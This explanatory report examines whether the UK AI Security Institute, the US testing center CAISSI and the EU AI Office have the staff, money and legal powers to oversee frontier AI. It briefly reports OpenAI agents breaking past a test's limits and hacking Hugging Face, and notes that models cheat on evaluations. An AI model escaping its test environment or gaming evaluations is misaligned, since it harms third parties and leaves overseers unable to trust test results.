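# Do governments have the staff, pay and purchasing power to oversee frontier AI?

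## What overseeing frontier AI requires, and which agencies do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work as an agent, which means carrying out a long task on a computer with little supervision. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be an ordinary product today.

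In 2023, governments began to set up bodies to examine frontier AI models. Officials worry that a model might help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and also about what a model might do without anyone asking. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Afterwards, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science and technology committee, asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

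### The work of an overseer

An overseer first needs access to the model. For a released product, that can be as simple as opening an account. An agency needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. The US testing center, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But an agency can get a closed model before release only through the company, because no one else has it. It also depends on the company to test a closed model with the safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them.

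Oversight also requires evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation of hacking skill might have the model attack a practice network and record how far it gets. A test of safeguards might have specialists spend days trying to get forbidden instructions from the model. Britain's AI Security Institute lists subjects that include cyber misuse, safeguards, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Checking the result may be harder than running the test. Models sometimes cheat on evaluations, a problem the US center has published a research post about, so somebody has to read through what the model did before relying on the score.

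The company that makes a model holds most of the evidence about it. Companies publish some of this evidence in a system card, which is released with the model and describes its tests and known weaknesses. Overseers have to read these documents and know enough to notice what is missing. Overseers also sometimes learn of incidents late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

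Someone must then decide whether the model may be released, and on what terms. A different body from the one that ran the tests may make that decision. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the department's testing center played only a peripheral part in the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

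The last task is enforcement, which means ordering a company to change something, restricting a model or imposing a fine. This requires a law that authorizes the action and lawyers who can defend it if the company challenges it in court.

### Capacity, and when a shortage binds

Administrative capacity is an agency's ability to carry out its tasks. It has four parts. The agency needs people who can design an evaluation or find flaws in a company's safety argument, and it needs money. It needs tools, chiefly computing power, testing software and secure places to work with a model that is still secret. It also needs procedures fast enough to put the people, money and tools to use while the results still matter.

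These parts are poor substitutes for one another. An agency can turn money into staff only as fast as hiring rules allow, and only if pay rules let it offer salaries that the right people will accept. A budget for computing power does little good if buying it takes longer than the gap between model generations.

Capacity in this sense excludes legal powers and political backing. An agency could have excellent staff but no authority to use them. The distinction matters because a regulator described as "too weak" may lack capacity, powers or backing, and the remedies differ. Building capacity takes a budget and better hiring rules, while the other problems call for a statute or support from a minister.

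A binding constraint is the shortage whose relief would improve the result most, while relieving the others would change little. Suppose companies release six models a year and an agency has enough staff to test ten, but the agency has no legal right to see models before release and the companies decline to show them. The agency can test none in advance, and hiring ten more testers would not change that. A legal right of access would let it test all six with its existing staff. If the agency instead had that right but only enough staff to test two models, a stronger law would add nothing, while each new team would let it test one more.

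In symbols, let *a* be the number of models the agency can obtain in a year, *t* the number it can test properly, and *d* the number on which someone can reach a decision and make it stick. The number of models that get full oversight is then at most

min(*a*, *t*, *d*).

Only raising the smallest of the three helps, and only until the next smallest takes over.

In real agencies, these quantities affect each other. The British institute has no legal right of access, yet companies give it models before release, and the documents accompanying OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models list weaknesses it found. Good testers may therefore be part of the reason it has access, in which case more *t* brings more *a*. A shortage can also make tests shallower without reducing their number. An agency with too few people may still examine all six models, but for only three days each, and miss problems that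 a month of testing would have found. From outside, its record would look the same as that of an agency that did the job well, so a count of completed evaluations is weak evidence that capacity is adequate.

### Three agencies

The rest of this report deals mainly with three public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the EU AI Office. Their staff figures come from different months and do not always measure the same thing, so each is given with its date where one is available.

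| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023, out of the Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | 2024 |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Total staff | about 250 (August 2025); about 200 (early 2026) | less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026) | more than 125, with 35 more planned (autumn 2025) |
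| Technical staff | about 90 (August 2025); about 100 (early 2026) | no separate figure | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026) |
| Budget | £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year appropriated; about $15 million with a loan (2026) | €46.5 million (2025 figure, not clearly annual) |
| Legal powers over companies | none; voluntary cooperation | none; voluntary agreements | can demand information and access, order corrections, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

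**The United Kingdom.** The British government launched the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023 with an initial £100 million, according to the institute's careers page. For most of its life, the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished that department in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put the institute under the Cabinet Office. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, places it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is compatible because that office contains the core Cabinet Office functions. The institute now sits closer to the prime minister, but the move gave it no power over companies.

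The institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Counts from early 2026 put the total nearer 200 and the technical staff at about 100. The drop in the total may be real, or it may reflect different ways of counting secondees and contractors. The technical figure is the better one for judging how many models the institute can test.

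The institute's funding figures are easier to reconcile. The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a £240 million settlement for it in June 2025, which is £60 million to £80 million a year if spread over three or four years. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but this was given as a single sum, not a yearly rate, so it cannot simply be added to the £66 million. The annual budget also does not show the institute's priority access to computing power from a public program worth more than £1.5 billion.

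**The United States.** The center has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and most writing from the following year uses that name. It became CAISSI in the second half of 2026. The center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in mid-June, still used CAISI, while Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used CAISSI on October 12. The "super intelligence" in the new name is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence and does not mean that the center deals only with hypothetical future systems.

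The center is meant to be the industry's main contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST also gives it the job of representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". This is an odd task for an overseer, but the center was not set up as a regulator.

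Two figures circulate for the US center's annual budget, and both are right. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November carried by ABC News, gives $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026, and almost six times as much for the British institute. The difference comes from a $10 million loan from a federal modernization fund, which adds $5 million a year to the regular $10 million budget for two years and then runs out. At the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025, the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, which matches Transformer's ratio and roughly fits the Associated Press's. A draft bill in Congress would authorize $100 million for the US center.

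The US center's staff size can only be estimated from a comparison. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many people. If the British institute had between 200 and 250, the US center had at most 65 to 85. The US center also had no permanent director in November.

**The European Union.** The AI Office is the only one of the three with a law to enforce. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2, 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access to do so. Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, up to restricting a model or taking it off the European market. Under Article 101 it can fine a company, including for refusing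 to provide documents or access, so it can inspect a model without first proving that the model is dangerous.

None of this amounts to prior approval, which would bar a product from sale until the regulator agrees. A company can release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it. The office was quick to use at least its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect.

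The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Press reports often give the maximum as 7% of turnover, as Transformer did in 2025, but that ceiling applies to violations of the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. For a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is therefore €600 million, not €1.4 billion. For a small developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies.

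The EU also amended the Act in 2026, through a law known as the AI Omnibus. This law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the system is part of a product that other EU law already regulates. The powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. Many member states are late in setting up the national authorities responsible for most enforcement of the high-risk rules, but that delay has little effect on frontier models.

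The office's staff total somewhat overstates its capacity to oversee frontier AI. More than 125 people worked there in autumn 2025, with 35 more due by the end of that year, but they had well over 100 responsibilities, many with little connection to frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. That number is a better comparison with the roughly 100 technical staff in London, although some of the British staff do research that no enforcement body would need. Transformer's comparison of the €46.5 million budget is also imprecise, because it uses the British institute's starting grant rather than its yearly spending.

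So the agency with the most testers cannot compel companies to cooperate, while the one that can has about a third as many people to evaluate what it obtains. The US center, in the country where most of the companies are, is short of both testers and legal power. People disagree about which shortage limits oversight most. Some think it is administrative capacity, and that skilled staff, money and faster procedures would improve oversight more than anything else. Others put legal power, access to models and political backing first, arguing that better staff add little to an agency that companies and ministers are free to ignore. A third group would stop trying to match the companies' expertise inside government and design oversight to need little of it, by making developers prove their own case or by having licensed private bodies check their work.

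## The case that capacity is the main limit

The people who think capacity is the main limit disagree about much else. In Washington they include researchers at the Institute for Progress, or IFP, a think tank that promotes faster scientific and technological progress. The America First Policy Institute, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, makes a similar case, although it is closely allied with President Trump and wants fewer rules for AI companies. In Brussels the critics include Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Their shared argument has three premises:

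1. Governments have already assigned the tasks that oversight requires.
2. The companies mostly cooperate with an agency that is able to do the work.
3. Much of the work goes undone because the agencies have too few people to do it.

If all of this is true, a new law would mostly add to the duties that government staff don't have time to carry out, and hiring more people would reduce that backlog.

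### Tasks without people

The American tasks come from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, and from the Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement of the testing center's new role. The administration wants the center to bring AI experts into government, develop evaluations and standards, monitor new American and foreign models, and share what it learns with other agencies, companies and standards bodies. These tasks are less binding than the EU AI Office's legal duties because, as IFP acknowledges in a footnote, the plan only recommends what agencies "should" do.

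The evidence that companies cooperate with governments is fairly good. The British institute tests models before release without any legal right to them. Transformer reported that 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models by mid-September 2025. But signing a code is a smaller concession than handing over an unreleased model with its safeguards off, so the companies are probably less cooperative than the number of signatures suggests.

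Agencies can do some of the most useful work without developers' cooperation. IFP lists questions that officials need answered, such as whether foreign models contain backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off) and how capable an open-weight model can become before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. Open-weight models are free to download, so the only limit is the number an agency can test, *t*.

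Testing also takes a lot of labor. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and retry failed steps, so testers have to try many setups to find out what the model can do at its best. Then they read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US government could mobilize experts in an AI crisis, found some capable federal teams, but they were often small and overextended. Most of the relevant expertise was in industry, universities and nonprofit research groups.

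The America First Policy Institute applies the argument to forecasting. It argues that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted AI's rising demand for electricity years in advance, but that the government "lacked the staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to do so. A mandate is different from capacity, though, and the institute wants Congress to write the US center into law as well as fund it, so that a later administration cannot easily redirect it. It also wants better foresight partly to remove regulations sooner. Its brief is good evidence that the government is short of expertise, but weaker evidence that expertise alone would produce oversight.

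Supporters of this view also argue that capacity has to come before legal powers. IFP argues that legislators who cannot find out what the models do will write poor laws, and that at present companies keep much of that knowledge secret and the government has few experts who could brief legislators. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, made a similar point about Europe to Transformer. Officials who set a threshold of computing power, or specify what an auditor must be able to see, need to understand how companies train and deploy models. On this account, good staff would in time bring better laws and better access, but legal powers alone would not bring in people who can use them.

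### The price of a working center

IFP put a price on the American shortage in 2026. It divided the center's tasks into four workstreams and estimated the staff each would need. It assumed that everyone earns $195,200, the 2025 maximum for Washington on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. It then multiplied the salary by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which is close to the ratio of 1.78 in NIST's own budget. Each employee therefore costs

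$195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360 a year.

Dividing the cost of each workstream by that figure gives the number of people in it.

| Workstream, for a fully equipped center | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
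| All four | $52.0 million | 148 |

The results come out almost exactly at whole numbers, so this is very likely how the think tank reached its costs. It then added support staff and a further 10% for other overhead. On top of that base it budgeted 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power. If *P* is the basic cost of all employees, including support staff, the whole budget is

*P* × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 *P*,

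or about $456,000 per employee. At that rate the $84 million that IFP estimates for an equipped center would employ about 184 people, and the $26 million for a limited one would employ 57.

The figure of 184 is best read as an upper estimate. IFP allows roughly one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would add 15 to 25 people to the 148 and bring the total cost to between $74 million and $79 million. An independent figure supports IFP's cost per head. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, the administration expects an extra $16.053 million for the center to support 34 new positions. That is about $472,000 each, within 4% of IFP's figure.

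IFP says that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The computing budget is also modest. The equipped center would have about $5.7 million a year for computing, or 8 percent of the base, and would have to run long tests of agents on every important new model.

The two versions of the center differ more in the breadth of their work than in its core. Even the limited center would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The equipped center's additional $58 million would pay for more frequent and comprehensive testing, hackathons, help for companies in protecting their intellectual property, and larger teams in international standards bodies. Only 109 of the 148 people in its workstreams would develop evaluations, write standards, monitor the field or run tests.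 Overseeing frontier AI alone would therefore cost a good deal less, and the first $26 million would probably improve oversight more than the last $26 million.

IFP also offers a much larger figure of $850 million a year, which is what the United States would spend on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This comparison is not very informative, because the work of testing a model does not grow with the size of the government that tests it. Comparing staff with the number and complexity of models would be more useful.

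### What Washington has offered

The same cost per employee gives a rough idea of what each American funding proposal would buy.

| Annual funding for the US center | Amount | Staff it would support at IFP's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriation, 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| With the modernization-fund loan, 2026 | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill to put the center into law | $20 million | 44 |
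| IFP's limited center | $26 million | 57 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's equipped center | $84 million | 184 |
| Figure proposed in Congress | $100 million | 219 |

These are not actual headcounts. The center may have more staff than its own funding can pay for, since other agencies can lend it people, but its 2026 funding is less than a fifth of what the equipped version would cost.

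The 2027 request would pay for roughly the limited version. Officials prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring. The amount requested varies slightly between documents. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put it at $28 million, apparently because they added the whole $17 million AI increase to a base that already included part of it.

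The increase would come while the center's parent agency, NIST, shrinks. The administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, down from $1,847.1 million in 2026, according to the House Science Committee. About $663 million of that drop is money that members of Congress had directed to particular recipients' projects, but the cut is still about 28% without it. The proposed cut weakens one of IFP's fallback plans, in which NIST's leaders would move money to the center from the agency's main research account. The administration wants to reduce the laboratories' part of that account from $843.9 million in 2026 to $729.2 million.

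The center has support from both parties in Congress but little funding. In April 2026 a group of House members asked the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work in full. Their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts funding for that work at $55 million, with less than a fifth going to the center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law. The vote was unanimous, and the bill would provide $20 million a year.

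Obernolte thinks the center needs far more. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported it. At a hearing in July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Obernolte again said the center needed close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center would benefit from more resources and said it had to be able to recruit talented people for temporary tours of duty.

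Obernolte's bill would only authorize spending. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriation, and it gave the center $10 million in each of the three years to 2026. On November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's own use. The government was running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws normally continue funding at the previous year's rate, which would give the center $10 million a year again, but without the loan. It may therefore have less to spend in late 2026 than it had in the spring.

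### The response to Claude Mythos

IFP argues that the spring of 2026 showed the harm this shortage can do. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Experts had warned for more than a year that models were approaching this point, yet the government was largely unprepared. In the days after the release, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies could use Mythos. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still had no access.

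A well-staffed center would plausibly have helped with some of this. A team that tracked each new model's hacking ability could have told the Treasury months earlier to expect something like Mythos, and the meeting with the banks could have followed a plan. CISA's problem is harder to attribute to a lack of capacity. It lacked access to the model, which an agreement between Anthropic and the White House could have provided without anyone hiring more testers.

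Officials were also fighting over who should be in charge. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a struggle, weeks after Mythos appeared, between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and factions friendly to the industry. Trump scrapped an executive order at the last minute, and announcements about the center's testing disappeared from NIST's website. A center with 184 employees might have had more influence in that struggle, but it could not have settled it, and the government would still not have agreed on what to do with the center's test results.

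CISA had a staffing problem that the government itself created. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that the agency lost roughly a third of its workforce after the administration's cuts. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) puts the departures at around 1,000 and describes a bill by three House Democrats that would make the agency work out what staff it needs. In October the White House started another AI task force, and CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

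Later that month, with these losses as background, Federal News Network published the commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), which argues that collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. "Rebuilding" is more pointed than IFP's "resourcing" because it implies that expertise has been lost. A larger budget may be enough for an agency that never had enough experts, but a government that has just cut an agency's staff has to change its mind first, or the next round of cuts may remove the new hires too.

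### More than 100 duties in Brussels

The EU offers a clearer test of the capacity argument because its law is already in place. In autumn 2025 the AI Office had just over one employee for each of its more than 100 responsibilities, and its planned hiring would have raised the ratio to at most about 1.6. The ratio is a crude indicator, because the responsibilities differ enormously in size and one official can handle several small ones, but it shows that the office could not assign a team of ten to every responsibility.

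In December 2024 the legislator Voss argued that the office's AI safety and compliance units, the part that matters most for frontier AI, should have at least 200 people between them, Transformer reported. That is 40 more than the whole office would have had after its planned hiring. In July 2026 the evaluation unit had 36 people, under a fifth of the number Voss wanted, although Voss's figure also covered compliance staff. It is unclear how Voss arrived at 200, and no published cost model like IFP's supports it.

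Uuk told Transformer that the office needed more staff to carry out its tasks and meet the law's deadlines. The British institute had about twice as many people and no AI law to enforce, and Uuk found it hard to understand why the EU was so much less ambitious. Uuk thought the Code of Practice made the shortage matter more, because frontier developers had shown interest in using it as a baseline for their conduct worldwide. The code also creates continuing work, because someone at the office has to read each signatory's safety documents, ask questions and judge the answers every time a company changes its practices.

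The AI Office's difficulty hiring is the best evidence for the capacity view. The office has legal powers, most of the leading companies have signed its code, and the Commission was trying to hire. But according to Uuk, applicants took other jobs while they waited for the Commission's slow procedures. More staff, or faster hiring, would have let the office do more of the work the law already requires.

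### Posts that nobody fills

Vacancies that look alike can have different causes. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon oversees its own use of AI. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in military AI through testing and monitoring, and also to remove policy barriers to its adoption. The division does not oversee the companies that make frontier models, but it needs some of the same kinds of people. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026.

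At first sight, this is what the capacity argument predicts. The department had a lot of AI to oversee, having reported 378 uses by that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A 2022 plan set out 64 pieces of work on responsible AI, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

Officials' explanation to auditors, however, had little to do with a lack of candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the office responsible was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during a reorganization that had moved it a step further from the secretary of defense. The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put speed first.

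A supporter of the capacity view could answer that three overworked people will always have other priorities, and that a missed meeting is one sign of a staff shortage. There is some support for this, since four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. But the department already had seven authorized posts it could have filled to relieve those three people, and it chose to leave them empty, so authorizing more posts would not have helped.

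IFP's estimate has the same problem. It assumes a fixed cost per employee and doesn't account for the months it takes to hire people, candidates who turn down a federal salary, or managers who leave posts vacant. IFP acknowledges that pay is a problem and recommends special appointments above the standard pay ceiling for senior researchers. Still, the $84 million budget covers 184 employees, and the center would have that many only if it filled every post. If it filled them at the Pentagon division's rate, it would have about 55 employees, two fewer than IFP's limited version, which would have less than a third of the budget.

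## The case that legal power, access and political backing come first

Even if the US center filled all 184 posts in IFP's budget, its testers could report a serious flaw in a new model and the company could still release the model, because no federal law requires the company or any other agency to act on the finding. Transformer argued in mid-2026 that the center already had the right expertise but might still lack the authority to do its job, even with as much money as the British institute gets.

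An agency without legal powers has to persuade either the company or an official who can give the company orders, and both can ignore it at any time. On this view, legal powers and political support have to come first, because extra testers won't make much difference without them.

### The US center in 2026

The best evidence for this view comes from the US center in 2026. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reported that the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic was part of the reason. Chris Fall replaced Burns. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

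On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in the center, and the administration told it to stop publishing its evaluations. The halt may not have covered everything, since NIST's website lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June.

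Senator Budd (2026), who mostly supported the new policy, complained about the halt in a letter to two White House officials. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the center be free to work alongside it and to publish where possible. He pointed out that the center's public reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

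Publishing results matters more to an agency that cannot give orders than to one that can. A company may fix a flaw because customers are about to read about it, and members of Congress can ask about a report only if they know it exists. There is still a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of what a model can hack would also help attackers.

The center also had little effect on one of the summer's biggest decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of concerns that users could get around their guardrails, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The center exists to answer questions like whether users can do that. It seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model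 could do.

Yet Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Seven officials took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, according to Politico, and none worked at the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

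The center had obtained the model and tested it, but its results seem to have had little influence. If a decision must rest on the tests to count as oversight, the smallest number in the formula min(*a*, *t*, *d*) was *d*, the number of models on which someone makes and enforces a decision. A larger staff might have finished testing sooner, which could have helped, but nothing required the officials making the decision to wait for the results or read them.

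The government as a whole did not lack power. By July 18 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The remedy in this case would be to require officials to consult the testers before using their existing powers, which is a much smaller change than giving the center powers of its own.

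Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing. By early November, the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (story carried by ABC News).

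Critics of that arrangement worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Being close to the head of government isn't necessarily a problem. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the institute, but it has its own directors and still publishes research. If the US center reports informally and cannot publish, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed a result.

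The usual American remedy is to put the center's role into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, would do this and calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the bill's funding the center could do roughly what it does now, a little better. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or ignore, but it would not by itself stop a president from dismissing the director, and the center's agreements with companies would still be voluntary.

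### Seventeen days in Britain

Britain's institute has far more staff than the American one and good relations with its own government, which makes it a better test of whether skill is enough. Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the institute. Jones reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic offered the model only to US organizations, so the institute could not open an account and test it after release either.

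In the same week, the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model. Its staff were equally skilled in both cases, and the difference was whether the company chose to cooperate. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would end up as the only one reviewing frontier AI.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our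 policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished testing it.

The request reportedly also covered three more models the companies had just launched, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Then the administration changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with the institute before release.

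*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic it lasted at least five weeks, from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reversal. The reversal gave the institute no new rights, since companies may share their models but do not have to.

The damage was probably modest, because the dispute affected only a few models and the institute could test any that went on general sale. But companies can fix flaws most easily before release. The episode also showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's main work with a request to two companies, which hiring more staff in London would not have prevented.

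Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute would need legislation to compel access. A British law could, for instance, make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a law would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a good reason to grant access that the institute could only request. It would be much less useful against an American export ban, because a company could not obey both governments and might stop selling the model in Britain. The EU's powers have a similar limit, since they apply to models that companies offer in Europe.

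### The prime minister's answer

The British government had a chance to address the question of powers at the end of November. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct the AI Security Institute, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter on November 29 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament that questions the prime minister.

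In the first passage, the directors said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. In the second, they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors were discussing the pace of AI progress in both passages and did not ask for legal powers, staff or money in either.

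Burnham answered with four principles, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the AI companies, which would give them far more access than the institute can insist on today.

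The government was more definite about resources. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not say how much the institute will get. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it, so the institute's findings should have a regular route to senior ministers.

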